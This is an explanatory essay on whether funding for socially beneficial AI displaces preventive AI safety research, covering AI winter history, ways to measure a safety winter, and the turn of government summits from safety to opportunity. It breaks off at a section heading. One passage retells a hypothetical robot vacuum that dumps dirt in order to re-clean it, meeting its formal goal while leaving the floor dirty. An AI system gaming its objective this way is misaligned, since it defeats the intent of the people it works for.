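# Socially Beneficial AI, Preventive Safety Research and the Danger of an AI Safety Winter

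## What do "socially beneficial AI", "preventive safety research" and "AI safety winter" mean?

Governments, foundations and companies fund AI work that they hope will serve the public. Some of the money goes to systems with visible benefits in medicine, education, climate policy or public services, and some goes to research that aims to keep AI from causing serious harm. In 2025 two writers on AI policy warned of an "AI safety winter", in which support for safety research collapses while AI booms. A related worry is that spending on visible benefits could contribute to the collapse, because both kinds of work draw on the same donors, officials and researchers.

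Suppose a foundation has $5 million left in its annual AI budget and can fund only one of two good proposals. A university hospital wants to build a model that searches known compounds for drugs against Alzheimer's disease. A small laboratory wants to develop a method for detecting when a language model is deceiving its users. The drug search could help patients with a well-known disease and give the foundation a result to announce. If the deception detector works, it will prevent harm, but nobody will be able to point to the harm it prevented.

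The funder's choice doesn't prove that the two fields compete in general. The rejected team may find another funder, and the Alzheimer's money may come from a donor who would never have given to AI safety. The worry about displacement, which economists also call "crowding out", is that thousands of such choices together lead to less safety work than there would have been if the other activity had not grown. Growth in one activity can also increase the other, which is called "crowding in".

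### Three kinds of work, and the cases between them

Socially beneficial AI is AI that people build or apply to meet a social need such as health, education or climate. Researchers often call it "AI for social good". In *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, Shi, Wang and Fang (2020) mention projects that guided the replacement of city water pipes, protected wildlife from poachers and spread information about HIV prevention among homeless young people. The Alzheimer's model is another example.

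Preventive safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, so funders have to pay for it before anyone has been harmed. Alignment research tries to make a system pursue the goals its designers intended. Evaluation, which includes the deception detector, tests a system for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Monitoring and safeguards catch or block problems once people are using the system. The governance that supports this work also counts. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes AI safety as a field that arose to confront dangers pre-emptively, amid debate over whether and when they would appear.

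Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the purpose, for example by training a larger model or getting the same performance from fewer chips. Most commercial money goes to this work and the products built around it. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, according to the Stanford AI Index figure cited in *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Anyone who blames health or climate projects for a shortage of safety funding would first have to rule out commercial investment as the cause.

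Some work, such as biosecurity, fits none of these definitions neatly. A system that spots outbreaks early, or flags orders for the DNA of dangerous viruses, looks like socially beneficial AI because it serves public health. It also guards against a catastrophe that somebody might one day cause with the help of AI. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, note more generally that safe and powerful AI could automate preventive measures against other catastrophes. Yet an outbreak detector doesn't make any AI model safer. Such work is usually called "AI resilience", which means strengthening society's defences against AI harms.

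Medical reliability is hard to classify for another reason. A team that stops a diagnostic model from giving confident wrong answers is preventing harm by an AI system, and it is also doing what the hospital needs before the model can help patients. Critch and Krueger observe that most work relevant to human survival is also relevant to smaller-scale safety and ethics problems. They warn, though, that a technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security. Two people could therefore classify the same grants in good faith and report very different safety budgets. Bias detection is another mixed case. *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, counts it as a safety tool alongside robustness testing, though many people on both sides of that old dispute would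 object. A sensible approach is to count the mixed cases separately and check whether a conclusion still holds when they are moved from one category to another.

### One agenda, then two literatures

The separation between benefit and safety is fairly recent. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) put both under one heading. This agenda grew out of a 2015 conference and became the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. It distinguished making AI more capable from maximising its benefit to society, and treated safety as part of that benefit. "Beneficial" meant good for society, and "robust" meant that people could count on those benefits because the systems would reliably do what their makers intended.

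The reasoning behind this is clearest in the agenda's discussion of validity. An engineer may prove that a system meets its formal requirements and still have built the wrong system. The agenda's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own dirt container, its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, which meets the requirement but leaves the floor dirty. On this view, a hospital that wants a useful diagnostic model already has a reason to pay for safety research, because without it the model may not deliver the benefit. The agenda also set three other problems: verification (proving that a system has the properties its designers specified), security against manipulation, and human control after the system starts to operate. It also covered forecasts of job losses and legal liability for self-driving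 cars.

Russell and colleagues needed another argument for research on more distant dangers, such as systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, because no present product depends on solving them. They compared the research to home insurance, which people buy without believing that their house will probably burn down. A non-negligible probability of trouble is likewise enough to justify a modest investment in safety. This is a good argument for spending something, but it doesn't establish how much, and it leaves a funder with no present beneficiary to compare with an Alzheimer's patient.

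Meanwhile, a separate literature on AI for social good was growing, focused on applications. Shi and colleagues collected 1,176 papers from major conferences between 2008 and 2019 and found 18 on social-good topics in 2008 and 246 in 2019. Healthcare made up 32% of the 2019 total. They acknowledge that "AI for social good" has no agreed definition. They argue that "social impact" is not a suitable substitute, because much of the research has had no impact yet and some that has had an impact may not have done good. They therefore define the field by eight domains: agriculture, education, environmental sustainability, healthcare, information manipulation, social care and urban planning, public safety, and transportation. A deception detector doesn't fit naturally into any of them. They set aside the "second-order problems" that AI solutions themselves create, such as unfairness or lack of accountability,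 and refer readers elsewhere for malicious use, which they call equally important.

Safety research also grew over part of the same period. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase from 2015 onward, along with a severe lack of work on concrete policies. Growth in both literatures doesn't rule out displacement, since safety research might have grown faster alone, but there is no evidence that it fell in those years.

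### The AI winters

The term "AI safety winter" comes from "AI winter", a period in which funding for AI as a whole, and interest in it, fall sharply. The usual account has two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993, and both followed promises that researchers could not keep. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill advised Britain's Science Research Council against funding the more ambitious part of the field, and the US Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from paying for work without direct military relevance. The 1980s brought a new boom in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to imitate a specialist. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications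 of the ACM, describes how the boom ended. Companies that had bought software to replace experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain it, and at the end of 1987 ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, abandoned its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle.

The name was three years old by then. On a conference panel in 1984, Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the government programmes and the startups fail, and everybody hurriedly renames their research projects. He noted that some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

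Haigh does not accept that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* bases this partly on membership of the AI interest group of the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, which grew from 1,241 when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. A few elite laboratories that depended on military contracts may well have suffered while the wider field grew. Haigh does accept that a bust began in the late 1980s, and extends it to two decades, but its effects were uneven. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* records that startups lost their investors, grants grew scarce and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, but Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses. Whether there was a winter, and how long it lasted, therefore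 depends on whether one looks at funding, society membership, conference attendance or teaching.

### Where "AI safety winter" comes from

An AI safety winter is a sustained fall in funding, political support or staffing for AI safety, and it can happen while AI itself is booming. The phrase seems to begin with Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, who put it in the title of a commentary in March 2025, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. (RUSI, the Royal United Services Institute, is a British think tank on defence and security.)

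Campos and Touzet had been watching the AI Action Summit in Paris the month before, which followed government summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul that had focused tightly on safety. By their account, France turned the event into a large and successful fundraiser, with banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The organisers sidelined the 100 scientists who had prepared an international report on AI risks, and did not follow up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Meanwhile, the sums for building AI were becoming enormous, with $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project and $112 billion in commitments that France announced at the summit. Campos and Touzet feared that governments would lose interest in managing the risks just as an investment race was making them worse.

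Their evidence is almost entirely about political attention. They give no figures for a decline in safety budgets, staff or research, and they list signs of a thaw: technical progress shown at the summit's side events, promising early drafts of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration while it continued to fund its AI Security Institute. They think a race for investment and national advantage is pushing safety aside, and they do not blame health or education projects. They suggest that future summits run on two tracks, one for governing the most advanced AI and one for its opportunities in the public interest. Although they coined the warning, their precedent is a case of crowding in. They say talk of benefits at the 1955 Geneva conference on the civilian uses of nuclear technology helped draw attention to nuclear safety.

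Other writers have described related but different fears. The forum post *What happens if we have another AI winter* considers a slump in AI itself. Many donors to AI safety hold wealth that rises and falls with AI stocks, so a crash would shrink their giving just as critics were mocking safety advocates as alarmists. Campos and Touzet worry about the opposite situation, in which AI succeeds and safety is left behind. An older argument reverses cause and effect. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) records the suggestion that researchers should avoid public talk of AI risk because it could jeopardise research funding and bring on another AI winter. Some people welcomed AI safety's setback in Paris, including MacCarthy (2025) in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*.

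### How to recognise a safety winter

Haigh's disagreement about the 1970s suggests that no single number will show whether AI safety is in a winter either. Four measures cover most of what people mean by a winter, and each has a level (the absolute amount) and a share (safety's proportion of the whole).

| Measure | Level | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Money for safety work per year, after inflation | Safety's part of all AI spending |
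| Political mandate | Laws, public bodies and official commitments in force | Safety's place on the agenda beside growth and defence |
| Staff | People who work mainly on safety | Safety staff as a part of all AI staff |
| Research output | Safety papers and usable methods per year | Safety's part of all AI research |

The level of safety work and its share of all AI work can move in opposite directions, and in a boom they usually will. If safety spending grows by 30% a year while all AI spending doubles each year, then after three years the safety budget is 2.2 times as large, but its share is just over a quarter of what it was. Reports of record safety funding and of a collapse in its share can therefore both be accurate. The same happens with research output. Senator counted the papers at AAAI, a leading AI conference, whose titles mention large language models: one in 2022, two in 2023,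 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. When one topic grows that fast, almost any other topic loses share, even if just as many people work on it.

A fall in safety's share of AI research still matters if the need for safety work grows with the number and power of AI systems, which is plausible. But it is weaker evidence of a winter than a fall in the total amount of safety work, and it is little evidence that socially beneficial projects are displacing that work when the whole field is growing for commercial reasons.

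Political mandate is the hardest of the four to measure, and it is easy to measure badly. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the Group of Seven's statement on AI that year. This is a telling sign of the political mood, but the German Marshall Fund describes "AI safety" as a term that has grown politically contentious since 2025, and officials who avoid it may continue the work under another name, as AI researchers did after 1987. Britain's AI Security Institute used to be called the AI Safety Institute. The mood also changes quickly. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* says that policymakers' interest has "waxed and waned dramatically", and by September 2026 it was growing again. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, reported that the resignation of Jacob Coxon,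 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had drawn attention to safety. Within days the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, while Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* quotes the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissing the fears as "made up".

One forecaster on an online forum defined a winter for AI as a whole as a drop of at least 50% in annual global investment, and in 2023 put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. That threshold makes sense for an industry of this size, because halving the 2024 corporate total would remove $126 billion of investment, which could hardly happen by accident.

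The 50% rule suits safety badly. The field is tiny by comparison, and its philanthropic side depends on a few large donors, much as AI in the 1960s depended on a few military sponsors. One foundation could halve a year's total by moving a large grant from December to January, even if its support for the field hadn't changed. Money can also run short while the total holds steady or rises. *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now*, which relies mostly on word of mouth, describes how grantmakers went within a month or two from having cash left over to having too little for the projects they wanted to support; one grant round drew far more applications than it could fund. A test based only on falling budgets would miss this shortage. It would also miss the loss that Campos and Touzet described, since a government can drop safety from its agenda without cutting a budget.

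A better rule for identifying an AI safety winter gives more weight to duration and breadth than to depth. The level must fall clearly on at least two of the four measures and stay down for two years or more. Two years is a judgement call. It would outlast the effects of a delayed grant or a single unfriendly summit, but it is much shorter than either of the AI winters in the usual account.

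## How could work on beneficial AI take resources away from safety?

A two-year fall in safety work could have many causes. Work on beneficial AI can be one of them only if it takes resources that safety would otherwise have had. These could be grant money, skilled researchers, computing power, the attention of officials and journalists, or the mandates of public institutions. Different people control each of these, and one can run short while the others are plentiful, so this section considers them separately after defining what counts as displacement.

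### Measuring displacement

Call the following ratio the displacement coefficient:

c = −(change in safety spending) / (change in beneficial-AI spending)

Both changes are measured against what would otherwise have happened. Suppose enthusiasm for medical AI adds $10 million to beneficial projects. If safety work loses $10 million as a result, c is 1, which is full displacement. If it loses $3 million, c is 0.3. If safety spending is unaffected, c is 0. If the enthusiasm brings in money for safety too, c is negative, which is crowding in.

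The hard part is knowing what would otherwise have happened. Take some invented figures, in millions of dollars. Over several years safety spending rises from 200 to 400, and spending on beneficial AI rises from 500 to 2,000. Safety's share of the two together falls from 28.6% (200 out of 700) to 16.7% (400 out of 2,400), although its level doubles. Someone who looks only at the share will see displacement. Someone who puts the raw changes into the formula will get −200/1,500, or about −0.13, and see crowding in. Both are guessing, since neither knows how much safety would have received if beneficial AI had stayed at 500. The answer depends entirely on that number:

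| Safety spending if beneficial AI had stayed at 500 | Actual safety spending | Effect of the growth in beneficial AI | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | +200 | −0.13 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 700 | 400 | −300 | 0.20 |
| 1,900 | 400 | −1,500 | 1 |

Full displacement is hard to believe in this example, because safety spending would have had to grow more than ninefold without the competition. But even a small value of c can be very bad for a small field. If safety spending would have stayed at 200 and the extra 1,500 for beneficial AI eliminated it, c would be only 0.13. Quoting c therefore makes little sense without also giving the level of safety spending.

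To estimate c from real data, an economist would need a jump in beneficial-AI spending that had nothing to do with safety, such as a large bequest that the donor restricted to medicine. The economist could then compare safety spending at institutions that received some of the money with safety spending at similar institutions that did not.

### Grant money

The scarce resource is money that a funder has not yet promised. Programme officers, the board and the donor decide where it goes. If the foundation with $5 million left funds the Alzheimer's drug search instead of the deception detector, c is 1 for that decision, provided that the detector would otherwise have received the money.

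Plenty of money can't move this way. A health ministry, for example, could not have spent its research budget on alignment. Such money lowers c for the field as a whole, as does any second funder who funds the rejected team.

Total research funding isn't fixed either. *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from the American think tank ITIF, cites a World Bank working paper that reviewed recent evidence and found that government research funding leads firms to spend more of their own money. This crowding in is between public and private money, so it doesn't settle whether funding one topic harms another.

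Another reason to expect safety to do badly in the competition for grants is that its results come late. The best evidence on late results comes from cancer drugs. To sell a new drug, a company usually has to run a trial until it can show that patients who take it live longer. This happens fairly soon with late-stage cancer, because many of the patients have little time left. With early-stage cancer, or a drug that prevents cancer, it can take many years, while the company's patent runs out. If a firm takes out a 20-year patent just before its trials begin, three years of trials leave it 17 years of protected sales, and 15 years of trials leave it five.

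In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (American Economic Review, 2015), Budish, Roin and Williams assembled new data on cancer trials and found several kinds of evidence that private investment favors shorter projects. They judged the value of the years of life lost as a result to be large. Williams told Manufacturing Chemist, in *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*, that there is "less investment in drugs that take a longer time to complete". The three economists suggest the fixed patent term and short-termism in firms as possible causes.

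Short-termism probably affects AI research too. A company wants results it can use in its next product, and a foundation wants something for its annual report. Patent expiry mostly isn't a concern, since few people hope to make money from a patent on an alignment method, and a charitable funder has no sales to protect.

A more basic problem with using the cancer study as evidence of displacement is that Budish and colleagues found underinvestment, which is compatible with a c of 0. The American Economic Association's *Long clinical trials may skew the research agenda for drug companies* describes a firm tempted to "shift resources" to quicker drugs, but firms might neglect prevention just as much if late-stage drugs did not exist, because prevention would still be a poor investment for them. If safety research is in the same position, cutting the budget for medical AI would not help it.

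The remedies that Budish and colleagues analyse are more useful here than their diagnosis. The remedies are targeted subsidies, changes to patents, and surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for survival. Safety research has rough equivalents of surrogate endpoints. For example, a funder can learn within a year whether a deception detector catches lies that testers have planted in a model. Catching planted lies is weaker evidence than catching real deception later, just as a shrinking tumour is weaker evidence than a longer life, but it gives an impatient funder an early result.

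### Skilled researchers

All AI projects need people who can train and test models, and these skills take years to learn. Researchers choose where to work, though employers can offer them more money. Work on beneficial AI could therefore hurt safety by drawing researchers away from it or by making them more expensive to hire.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented?* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers studied how easily scientists move between topics, using evidence from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Most applicants propose their own ideas, but the agency also sets aside sums of roughly $2–3 million for narrow topics such as paediatric brain tumours. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more than the losers,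 and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

He also estimated what it costs to make a scientist change direction, using the size of each grant, the distance between its topic and the scientist's earlier work, and the scientist's decision whether to apply. Scientists would expect about $4 million, much more than any ordinary NIH grant, to change their research by 30%, a shift that is common in his data. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers expresses the same result as a trade-off, in which an average scientist is indifferent between a fourfold increase in expected funding and a next project that is one standard deviation closer to past work. The reasons include equipment, since single instruments routinely cost over $100,000, as well as specialised knowledge and simple preference.

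If AI researchers are similar, modest grants for beneficial AI will not draw many of them away from safety. An alignment researcher is unlikely to switch to crop diseases because of a new $2 million programme. The same reluctance to change fields makes it harder for safety research to grow. It would also make an AI safety winter hard to reverse, because people who had left would need a good reason to come back.

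AI researchers may move between topics more easily than Myers's biologists do, because they share software and methods across topics and don't have a laboratory full of instruments to abandon. The size of the change also depends on their specialty. Someone who tests medical models for confident mistakes could probably learn to test chatbots for deception fairly quickly, whereas someone who works on the theory of human control would find a hospital project a big change. Myers also studied established scientists with a record of publications. Doctoral students have published much less, and a professor with new money for health projects can steer them into health from the start. If beneficial AI does take people from safety, it probably takes them mostly at this stage, before they have worked on safety.

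Rising salaries can displace safety work even if nobody changes jobs. Suppose a safety budget stays at 200 while salaries for AI researchers rise by 25%. The budget now buys what 160 would have bought before, which is 20% less work. The displacement coefficient c is still 0, despite this loss, because safety spending has not changed. The 20% figure assumes that the whole budget goes on salaries. If salaries are 60% of the budget and other prices stay the same, costs rise by 15% and the loss is about 13%.

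Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when the American government spends more on research, much of the money goes into higher wages for existing researchers, because most research spending is pay and the number of trained scientists can't rise quickly. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), Goolsbee's data ran from 1968 to 1994, when much federal research was military. Aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained, while civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, reports that federal research spending rose by 11% as a fraction of national income during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. On Goolsbee's estimates,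 this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' wages by 5%.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the government gets for its money may be 30–50% too high. He also concluded that government research crowds out some private research, even at firms that never applied for a grant, because those firms have to match the higher wages. A safety laboratory that hires from the same pool as a generously funded health programme also has to match higher wages, which can reduce the research it does.

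Work on beneficial AI would draw researchers away from safety most strongly in the short run. Freeman and Salzman describe how higher pay attracts students to engineering, but they take years to train, so wages and enrolments tend to rise and fall in cycles. Foreign students can respond faster. In Romer's figures for natural science and engineering, the number of American citizens earning doctorates each year rose from about 8,000 in 1986 to 10,000 in 1995, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. A country that admits foreign researchers freely will therefore see less of this displacement.

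Later work on research spending is also more optimistic than Goolsbee's. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined all the significant post-war changes in the research budgets of five large federal agencies. They found more spending outside defence led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher productivity in business, with returns of 140–210%. Such returns would be hard to explain if the money had mostly gone into higher pay. A Congressional Budget Office working paper, described in Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off?* (2026), estimates part of the benefit from the way federal research money increases the number of scientists and their education. A big programme in medical AI might do the same for AI researchers, and some of them might later work on safety.

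In AI, the effect depends largely on who is pushing up salaries. Hospitals and development charities rarely outbid technology companies. If beneficial projects caused one fifth of the 25% rise in salaries and commercial demand caused the rest, the projects would have added 5% to the safety laboratory's costs and reduced its work by just under 5%.

### Computing power

An AI company may be shorter of chips than of money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company whose managers divide its computing power, or "compute", among capability research, safety research and customers. A chip in use for one purpose is unavailable for the others. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and notes the company's statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

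In this model, beneficial AI projects are mainly customers. A hospital that summarises patient notes with a large model uses chips that could have run safety experiments, and so does a bank or a software firm. Gan assumes, for the sake of the calculation, that 50% of chips go to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Beneficial projects would use some part of the 45%. Without them, the company would have no particular reason to give their chips to safety, since it could sell the capacity to other customers.

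The difference between safety's share of compute and the amount it receives is especially large here because compute grows so fast. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share gives safety researchers eight times as many chips after 18 months. Even if their share fell to 2% over that time, they would have 3.2 times as many chips as at the start. Gan assumes that progress in safety depends on the share of compute, so in the model the fall to 2% would slow progress despite the extra chips. If progress depends on the amount instead, the researchers would be much better off. As far as I can tell, there are no data to show which assumption is right, and the answer greatly affects how worrying a falling share is.

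Gan also finds that a company should do much of its extra safety research early, because early knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage. In the baseline scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose about two months' worth of services. The 75% is Gan's own judgement, used as an input to the model, so the result is useful mainly for comparing policies. Still, it suggests that if a company took chips away from safety research, returning them two years later would not fully make up for the loss.

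Gan also asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends on how much customers gain when the race to build stronger models ends and its chips go to them. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. From those figures, Gan calculates that taking compute from capability research would sacrifice less. So a company that wants more chips for safety should take them from capability research before taking them from customers such as hospitals.

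This channel fails when chips can't switch between uses. Gan notes Anthropic's warning that if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that suits them poorly. The channel also fails when a beneficial project runs on its own hardware, as a small model for spotting crop disease easily could. But it may become more important with time. The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that AI models can do AI research. The more they do, the more a safety team can use chips in place of scarce people, and the more a shortage of chips will hurt it.

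### Attention

When ministers divide up their limited time and editors their limited front-page space, both pay attention to what the public rewards. This has long put prevention at a disadvantage. People don't see the flood that a levee prevented, but after a levee breaks, they see the official who brings money for the victims on the evening news.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters respond differently to federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. For each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties, they added up both kinds of spending over the three years before each presidential election from 1988 to 2004 and matched the totals with the county's election results. They compared each county with itself across the five elections and controlled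 for national swings, storm damage and the incumbent party's previous vote in the county.

If disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a head, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 of it prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

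Healy and Malhotra found that presidents steer relief to places that already support them, which could bias the study's results. Controlling for the previous vote should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of spending is large, and it held up under many checks.

Healy and Malhotra list several possible reasons why voters ignore preparedness, including that they can't see the harm it prevents, but their tests support a different one, that people like to receive money personally. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not relief that paid for shared things such as clearing debris, even though anyone can see debris disappear. Neither confusion about whom to thank nor project size seems to be the reason, because voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, or for very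 large ones. The researchers couldn't properly test the preference for personal payments on preparedness, because only 0.4% of that spending went to individuals. They also had no measure of press coverage.

This complicates the comparison with AI. The finding that carries over well is that a politician who pays for safety research should not expect votes for it. But a diagnostic model for public hospitals is also a shared good, more like debris clearance than a cheque, and nothing in the study suggests that voters would reward it. Beneficial AI may still win a minister's attention because it gives the minister something to announce, but Healy and Malhotra did not test that. Their $15 figure does not carry over either, because floods happen often enough for economists to measure what preparedness saves, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

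Attention can also return quickly, and fade just as quickly. Experts had been warning about California's levees for some time, and in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of the state's voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Late in 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions were not identical, but the drop is too large for the wording to explain. An AI accident might cause a similar brief surge of interest in safety research, and funders would then have a year or two to turn that interest into something permanent.

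Voters may reward prevention more when they can see it. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger notices. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the communities may have differed in other ways.

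### Institutional mandates

Project Impact also shows how a mandate can disappear. The new administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the same day as an earthquake near Seattle, and the programme was later credited with limiting the damage. Public bodies have limited staff, and ministers and legislators can change what those bodies must do. If a government told its AI safety institute to help hospitals adopt AI as well, but gave it no new staff, the institute would have less time to test models. Recorded safety spending might not change, because the institute's budget would be the same.

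Disaster preparedness in the US after 2001 shows how hard such shifts are to interpret. Spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a head in the 2000 election cycle to $0.53 in the 2004 cycle, which Healy and Malhotra attribute to a shift of priorities towards terrorism. But if grants to fire departments are included, most of which had to do with terrorism, preparedness spending rose to $3.55 a head. Whether the government was doing less to prevent disasters therefore depends on which disasters one counts. If an AI institute moved from studying loss of control to studying cyberattacks, whether it was doing less safety work would likewise depend on which risks one counted.

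Legislators also tend to hear from people who already need help. In the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers describes how members of Congress ask the NIH for research on particular diseases. He cites work by Hegde and Sampat, who found that these diseases often turn up in the agency's targeted calls and that lobbying by patients' groups is a major reason. Alzheimer's patients and their families can write to their representatives, but the people a deception detector might one day protect don't know that they have a reason to write.

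Agency staff have some power to resist political pressure over what they fund. The NIH officials Myers interviewed said they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants, and one institute director described the calls as a way to open up neglected fields. When Congress asked for work on the Zika virus, the agency put it into a broader call for countermeasures against a range of dangerous microbes. Officials with that freedom could protect safety research when a minister favours work with visible benefits, or write a call for medical AI that also funds testing methods safety researchers need.

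A wider mandate can even help safety research if money comes with it. An institute that also tests diagnostic models for hospitals would employ more evaluators, and some of their methods would work on other systems. It would also have daily users, which safety research usually lacks, and they would complain if a minister tried to close it.

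## Did governments' turn from safety to opportunity amount to a winter?

In November 2023 the British government invited other governments and the leading AI companies to Bletchley Park to discuss what could go wrong with the most advanced AI. Fifteen months later, at the third summit in the series, in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Institutes and grant programmes change more slowly than speeches, though people who had worked on the first summit understandably thought governments had given up. British public spending on AI safety rose after the Paris summit. The American government kept its safety institute's small budget roughly level but took away much of the institute's influence.

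### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. According to *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), Britain and the US also created the first AI safety institutes, and the participants announced a scientific report on the risks. In Seoul, in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union promised to create their own institutes or equivalent bodies, and companies, two of them Chinese, signed commitments to identify and prevent risks. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada have since opened institutes. Torchio notes that public interest was already declining before the Paris summit.

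France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the organisers relegated discussion of the finished International AI Safety Report to a back room, outside groups hastily arranged sessions on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and the final statement contained no substantial commitments on safety.

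The US and Britain refused to sign it, but their refusals are poor evidence of their attitudes to safety. According to a newspaper report that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, the Americans had insisted that the text not mention existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The British complained that it did not deal enough with national security, which suggests they wanted more about risk. In *Expert Comment*, a response from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green interpret the British refusal as a strategic alignment with Washington and a preference for lighter regulation, but both explanations could be true.

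Other international bodies changed their tone too. In its 2023 code of conduct, the Group of Seven (G7) asked companies to test models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. According to Kraus, the main worries left in the G7's 2025 prosperity statement were strain on power grids and the exclusion of some people from AI's benefits. NATO adopted a plan to bring new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need. A 2024 pledge by AI companies to protect elections had expired, and nobody replaced it at the Munich Security Conference.

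Kraus also traces the G7's statements back to before ChatGPT, which makes 2025 look less unusual. The statements of 2017 and 2018 were mostly about growth and benefits, with some attention to risk. The emphasis on risk in 2023 was the exception, so the decline looks steepest when measured from that year. Some of the work from 2023 also survived. By February 2026, 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under the 2023 code of conduct.

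That figure comes from a panel at the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which the Indian government built around development and public benefit. If socially beneficial AI were pushing safety aside, this should have been most visible there. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records that ministers from Singapore and Malaysia took part, along with Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and a vice-president of the World Bank. The Malaysian minister described a new safety network for South-East Asia. Cormann said that "occasionally we should actually pause", and the investor Jaan Tallinn called for a slowdown until scientists broadly agree that more powerful systems are safe.

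AI Safety Connect, which holds such meetings alongside each summit, had organised the panel. So safety, once the subject of the summits, had become a side event, though one that ministers attended. On the summit's last day, Britain announced new money for alignment research.

### What changed at the two institutes

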